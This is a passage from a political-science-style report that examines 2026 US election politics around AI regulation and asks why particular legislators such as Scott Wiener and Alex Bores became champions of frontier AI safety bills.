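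By December 3 he was asking for much more. At an Axios event, he called for "very strong action" within the new Congress's first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wanted to block recursive self-improvement until strong guardrails exist, and perhaps permanently. He also wanted to cap the computing power that companies devote to research, development and training, leaving the rest for consumer products and safety research.

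In 2024 Wiener rejected licensing because he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train. His position has changed a great deal, because a cap would limit how large models could be, even though it would not single out particular ones. A cap would also be difficult to enforce, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers, and inspectors would have to tell which they were doing.

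A new member of Congress has little power to bring any of this about. Pho (2026) notes in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that Wiener's reputation does not guarantee him influence as a freshman. He wants a seat on a select committee on AI, but House Democrats have not decided to create one.

### Why the industry fought Bores and not Wiener

Leading the Future has not publicly explained the difference, so any answer is partly guesswork, but timing is a likely reason. When the network named Bores its first target in November 2025, Hochul had not yet acted on the RAISE Act, and an attack on its sponsor might still influence her. Newsom had already signed SB 53 two months earlier.

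The two laws also differed. The RAISE Act as passed would have banned some releases, while SB 53 relied on disclosure. The network later supported Hochul's version of the RAISE Act, which is close to SB 53. But Wiener's SB 1047 had been at least as strict as Bores's bill, so a network that wanted to punish legislators for ambitious bills had reason to target him too.

The network might also have gained little by beating Wiener, since Chakrabarti wanted licensing and both he and Chan wanted to halt data centers. But this explanation is incomplete, because the network attacked Bores even though Lasher also supported a data center moratorium. Wiener may also have been harder to damage. He had represented San Francisco for fifteen years, and the network has said that ads work best on candidates voters don't know.

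By the general election, the experience in Manhattan may have been a deterrent. The attacks there had drawn $19 million in outside support for Bores, about six times what Wiener reportedly received from Public First Action. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both AI networks had largely withdrawn from direct support in most general elections by then.

### Was November a verdict on AI?

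Bores told Miller and colleagues that allying with "the worst parts of the AI industry is just kryptonite for a campaign". Casar called the results an "early tremor" of a larger political earthquake over AI, and Brad Carson of Public First described AI safety as a litmus test for 2028. All three already wanted stricter AI rules.

Democrats who campaigned against data centers won the governorship of Texas and a Senate seat in Ohio. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), though at least one of these measures concerned battery storage. Manny Rutinel, who had promoted state AI laws in Colorado's legislature and made them central to his campaign, won a House seat there. His race is better evidence than Wiener's that a candidate with such a record can beat a Republican, although the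 year was so good for Democrats that candidates with many kinds of records won.

Polls differ widely on how much voters cared about data centers and AI. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. MeriTalk puts the combined figure at 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

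Differences between the poll questions probably explain most of the gap. People readily call an issue major when a pollster asks about it by name, but they are much less likely to rank it above the cost of living when they choose from a list. Buchanan's party had just lost and might want to play down the issue, but the Democratic firm Blue Rose also found that AI ranked low. Buchanan's respondents still put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, along with health insurers and drug companies, so voters can want AI regulated without choosing a candidate because of it.

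The best evidence linking opposition to data centers with the Democratic victory is an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opponents of data centers favored the local Democrat for the House by 48 percent to 25, and the association held after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The survey does not establish that the issue changed anyone's vote, since people may also adopt the positions of candidates they already like.

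The same survey is less encouraging for frontier safety advocates. When opponents of data centers explained their reasons in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Someone who voted against a data center because of its water use does not necessarily want Congress to test models for biological weapons risks or cap the computing power used to train them.

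## Do districts, training, donors or ambition explain who became a champion?

Public demand doesn't explain why Wiener, Bores and the others wrote bills on catastrophic AI risk. Few voters were asking for such laws at the time, and most of their fellow legislators faced similar voters but didn't take up the subject.

Many of those colleagues were sympathetic. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Of the 129 offices that answered, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI then than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The true share may be lower, because only about 2 percent responded and people who care about AI were probably likelier to answer. But clearly, far more legislators were sympathetic than wrote frontier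 AI safety bills.

### Policy entrepreneurs

Political scientists call a person who pushes a new idea into law a "policy entrepreneur". John Kingdon, who popularized the term in 1984, defined them by their willingness to invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a later return (quoted in Mintrom, 2019, *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*). In Kingdon's account, policy changes when people recognize a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood favors action at the same time. These openings are short, so a good entrepreneur prepares the proposal beforehand.

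If the theory is right, champions should have done similar work on other subjects, worked in teams, and tried again after defeats. Mintrom cites a study of school choice in Minnesota, where experienced legislators worked closely with outsiders who supplied the ideas. Wiener's alliance with the three groups that sponsored SB 1047 looks similar. He had already fought long battles over housing and net neutrality, and he published his outline less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Blumenthal also fits the theory, given his lawsuits against tobacco companies and his bill on children's safety online.

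The idea that legislators knowingly took a political risk for later gain fits Wiener less well. He said in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025) that he had expected SB 1047 to be "a typical tech regulation bill", with some opposition and some negotiation.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how policy entrepreneurs got early AI bills passed. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. His opponents disputed that the software was racially biased, so he dropped a requirement to show it was unbiased and kept one to make its workings public. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. In SB 53, Wiener similarly gave up liability and kept disclosure. This research explains the form of the successful bills better than it explains who wrote them.

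The theory has the same weakness. Mintrom writes that policy entrepreneurs "reveal themselves through their attempts" to change policy, so researchers can identify them only after they have acted. Persistence can't explain who became a champion, because a legislator has to persist to count as one. An explanation has to rest on something that was true before the bills.

### The constituencies

The table describes the places the main champions represented when they wrote their bills. Figures without a decimal point are rounded.

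| Legislator | Constituency | Partisan lean | Adults with a bachelor's degree | Main employers and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | State Senate district of about 1 million people: San Francisco and northern San Mateo County | 59.9% registered Democrats, 7.0% Republicans; Biden won 84.4% in 2020 | About 60% in San Francisco | City government, hospitals, software; headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic |
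| Alex Bores | Assembly district on Manhattan's East Side | Bores won 73.2% in 2024 | About 80%, on older data | Midtown offices and hospitals |
| Daniel Didech | Illinois House district in Chicago's northern suburbs | Lake County, where he lives, gave Biden about 60% in 2020 | Nearly half in Lake County | Drug and medical companies; the computer seller CDW |
| Richard Blumenthal | Connecticut | Harris won by about 14 points in 2024 | Just over 40% | Insurance, hospitals, submarines, jet engines |
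| Ted Lieu | US House district on the Los Angeles coast | Lieu won about 69% in 2024 | Well over half | Aerospace, entertainment; the social media company Snap |
| Don Beyer | US House district in northern Virginia, near Washington | Beyer won more than 70% in 2024 | Well over half | The Pentagon, defense contractors; Amazon's second headquarters |

The figures for Bores's district come from *Assembly District 73*, a census profile by LATFOR, New York's redistricting task force, which uses data from 2008 to 2012 and older boundaries. At that time, 40.4 percent of adults over 25 had a graduate or professional degree, and nearly a third of households earned at least $200,000 a year.

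Most of these districts are richer, better educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole. The same is true of a large share of the districts that elect Democrats, so it doesn't explain much about why these six legislators acted.

### Safe seats

Wiener, Bores, Lieu and Beyer all held safe Democratic seats, so they could anger an industry without much risk of losing to a Republican. Blumenthal's state is less heavily Democratic, but he won by about 15 points in 2022.

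Mary Edly-Allen is the clearest exception. She lost a suburban Illinois House seat to a Republican in 2020 and returned to the legislature as a senator two years later. She led SB 315 through the Senate even though that loss might have made her cautious.

Safe seats are too common to explain much about who became a champion. Pelosi, Lofgren and Khanna also had them, and all three opposed SB 1047. A safe seat may have made it easier for Wiener to write the bill, but it also let Pelosi ignore the bill's supporters.

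"Safe" here also means safe only in the general election. Bores first won his Assembly seat in 2022 with 28.6 percent of the vote in a five-way primary, 439 votes ahead of the runner-up. He introduced the RAISE Act less than three years later, when a well-funded primary challenger might have seriously threatened him.

### Technology districts

A district with many AI companies could make its legislator more or less likely to champion a safety bill, because it contains both people who worry about the technology and employers who dislike regulation.

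Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes San Francisco as the center of the AI revolution. People from the city's AI companies got Wiener interested in safety before he wrote SB 1047, so the timing fits the idea that his district influenced him. He also told Frazier and colleagues that tech workers stop him on the street to thank him. He said that polls, including one run jointly by supporters and opponents, put statewide support for the bill at close to 80 percent, with tech workers more favorable than the general public. Frazier doubted that polls on AI mean much, because people know little about the subject. Wiener concedes that AI matters less to his constituents than housing does.

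Comparing Wiener with Pelosi is the best test of whether districts explain who became a champion. Everyone in her congressional district also lives in his State Senate district, yet she opposed his bill. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it, as did Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo, who represented Silicon Valley. Eshoo had, however, introduced a federal disclosure bill with Beyer.

State Senator Josh Becker represents part of Silicon Valley, in a district where 52.5 percent of voters are registered Democrats and 14.9 percent are Republicans. Wiener counts him among the members who know technology well, but Becker did not take the lead on either of California's frontier bills.

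Didech and Blumenthal had no comparable AI industry at home. Wiener's district probably explains how he heard about the problem so early, but not why he and Pelosi, who had the same constituents, came to opposite conclusions.

### Technical training

Bores and Lieu have degrees in computer science, and both wrote AI bills early. According to New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024), earlier research found that state legislators educated in science and engineering often champion evidence-based policies and become trusted sources for their colleagues. Bores could plausibly have played that role in Albany.

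Beyer began studying machine learning only after he entered Congress, so his interest in AI policy may have led him to study it.

Wiener, Blumenthal and Didech are lawyers. Wiener and Didech led two of the three state laws through at least one chamber, relying on advisers and outside groups for technical questions. In Congress, Blumenthal called for licensing in 2023, while Lieu and Beyer, who have technical training, proposed a commission and disclosure rules. Their training evidently didn't lead them to stricter bills.

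Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who worked with Lieu on the House task force, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, but he helped write a federal draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development. Party may explain why he and Bores differ, but a technical education doesn't always lead legislators to support state AI safety legislation like Bores's.

Jerry McNerney has a doctorate in mathematics, and Wiener praises his knowledge of AI. He joined the State Senate in December 2024, after the fight over SB 1047. His main AI bill in 2025 concerned automated firing, and his later law provides for voluntary checks of frontier models.

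### Advocates and donors

Advocates' involvement explains Wiener's bill fairly well. The salons he attended came before the bill, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the bill's three sponsors supplied many of its specifics and much of its support.

Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, says that legislators turned to AI safety groups largely because "they were the only ones who showed up". Wiener's own story lends this some support, since he says he sent his outline to investors and heard almost nothing back. But if the groups were willing to talk to any legislator, their eagerness explains what was in the bill better than it explains why Wiener was the one who wrote it.

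Experimental evidence suggests that outsiders can get legislators' attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested different messages about AI policy on state legislators. Compared with a control message, expert information raised their engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. LSE's summary of the experiment, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that ethical harm interested legislators of both parties as much as economic competitiveness did. Paying attention to a message takes far less commitment than spending two years on a bill, but it may be a first step toward championing one.

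Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in more professional legislatures, which have longer sessions, better pay and more staff. California, New York and Illinois all have such legislatures. These resources may matter more than any of the personal traits, because a part-time legislator with no aides would struggle to negotiate with OpenAI and Anthropic for months. Part-time legislators can still write AI bills, as Doug Fiefia did with his transparency bill in Utah.

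There is less evidence about whether advocates influenced the other champions. Blumenthal came to support a new agency during his 2023 hearings, after several experts had testified, but holding the hearings was his own choice.

Donors are a much weaker explanation, mainly because of the dates. Transformer reported that when Wiener and Bores announced their runs for Congress in October 2025, people wrote long posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, urging readers to donate. Many commenters said they were giving each man the legal maximum of about $7,000. By then, SB 1047 had been introduced 20 months earlier and the RAISE Act had already passed. The super PAC money came even later, so neither it nor the individual donations can explain why either man wrote his bill.

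It is harder to rule out that the champions expected money. In 2022, donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks seriously, backed Carrick Flynn, who lost a Democratic House primary in Oregon. A legislator looking for donations could have noticed them. But Wiener says that SB 1047 lost him some of his own supporters, and nobody had promised him a super PAC in 2023. Campaign filings from before he introduced the bill would test this motive better than any evidence from 2026.

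### Ambition

Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress soon after leading major AI bills, and a new subject is a good way for a state legislator to get national attention. Bores may have hoped for higher office all along, but when he introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, he couldn't have known that Jerry Nadler's seat was about to open. Nadler did not announce his retirement until that September.

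Wiener's interest in Pelosi's seat was widely known by the summer of 2024. SB 1047 was a poor way to help himself win it, because the bill put him in conflict with Pelosi, the mayor and many technology investors. He says he didn't expect such a big fight, which also makes it less likely that he planned on the fame it brought him.

Blumenthal is 80 and Beyer is 76, and neither has an obvious next office to seek. Lieu has risen in the House leadership, but there is no sign that his AI bills were the reason.

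Other ambitious Democrats did not lead frontier safety bills. Micah Lasher, who ran for the same seat as Bores and won, wrote bills on AI in hiring and lending and co-sponsored the RAISE Act without leading it. Newsom, who was expected to run for president, vetoed SB 1047. Ambition may lead a politician to look for a signature issue, but these politicians variously supported frontier safety bills, opposed them, or focused on other AI issues.

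### How far six cases can go

Six cases can disprove a claim that every champion must have some trait. Wiener became a champion without a technical degree, and Blumenthal became one without an AI industry in his home state. But so few cases can't show how much a trait raises the chance that a legislator will act. Estimating that would require counting the Democrats with safe seats, computer science degrees or friends in AI safety who never wrote a frontier bill, and they probably far outnumber the champions. Jacobson and colleagues faced a similar limit, because their case studies covered only bills that became law.

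The six also influenced one another. Bores and Didech built on earlier states' bills, and Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he worked with legislators from New York and other states. Because their decisions to act were not independent, the six cases are even weaker evidence.

The evidence for party is somewhat better than the evidence for the other explanations. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI to looser oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Grossmann, in *Making AI policy*, reports research by Heonuk Ha that found Democrats in Congress were more active on AI legislation than Republicans, and also more positive in promoting the technology. Party helps explain why most champions are Democrats, but it doesn't explain why so few members of the party took up these bills.

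The champions probably came to the subject in different ways. Wiener's constituents were worried, and he had a habit of taking on difficult bills. Bores had the training to write such a bill. Blumenthal chaired a relevant subcommittee and had spent decades suing large companies. Didech sat on a committee for cybersecurity and data, and he could adapt other states' laws.

Vanessa Aronson, the only candidate listed on the November ballot to succeed Bores, will represent his Assembly district from 2027. If she also takes up frontier AI, the district may have mattered more than it now appears, though she could also be continuing his best-known work.
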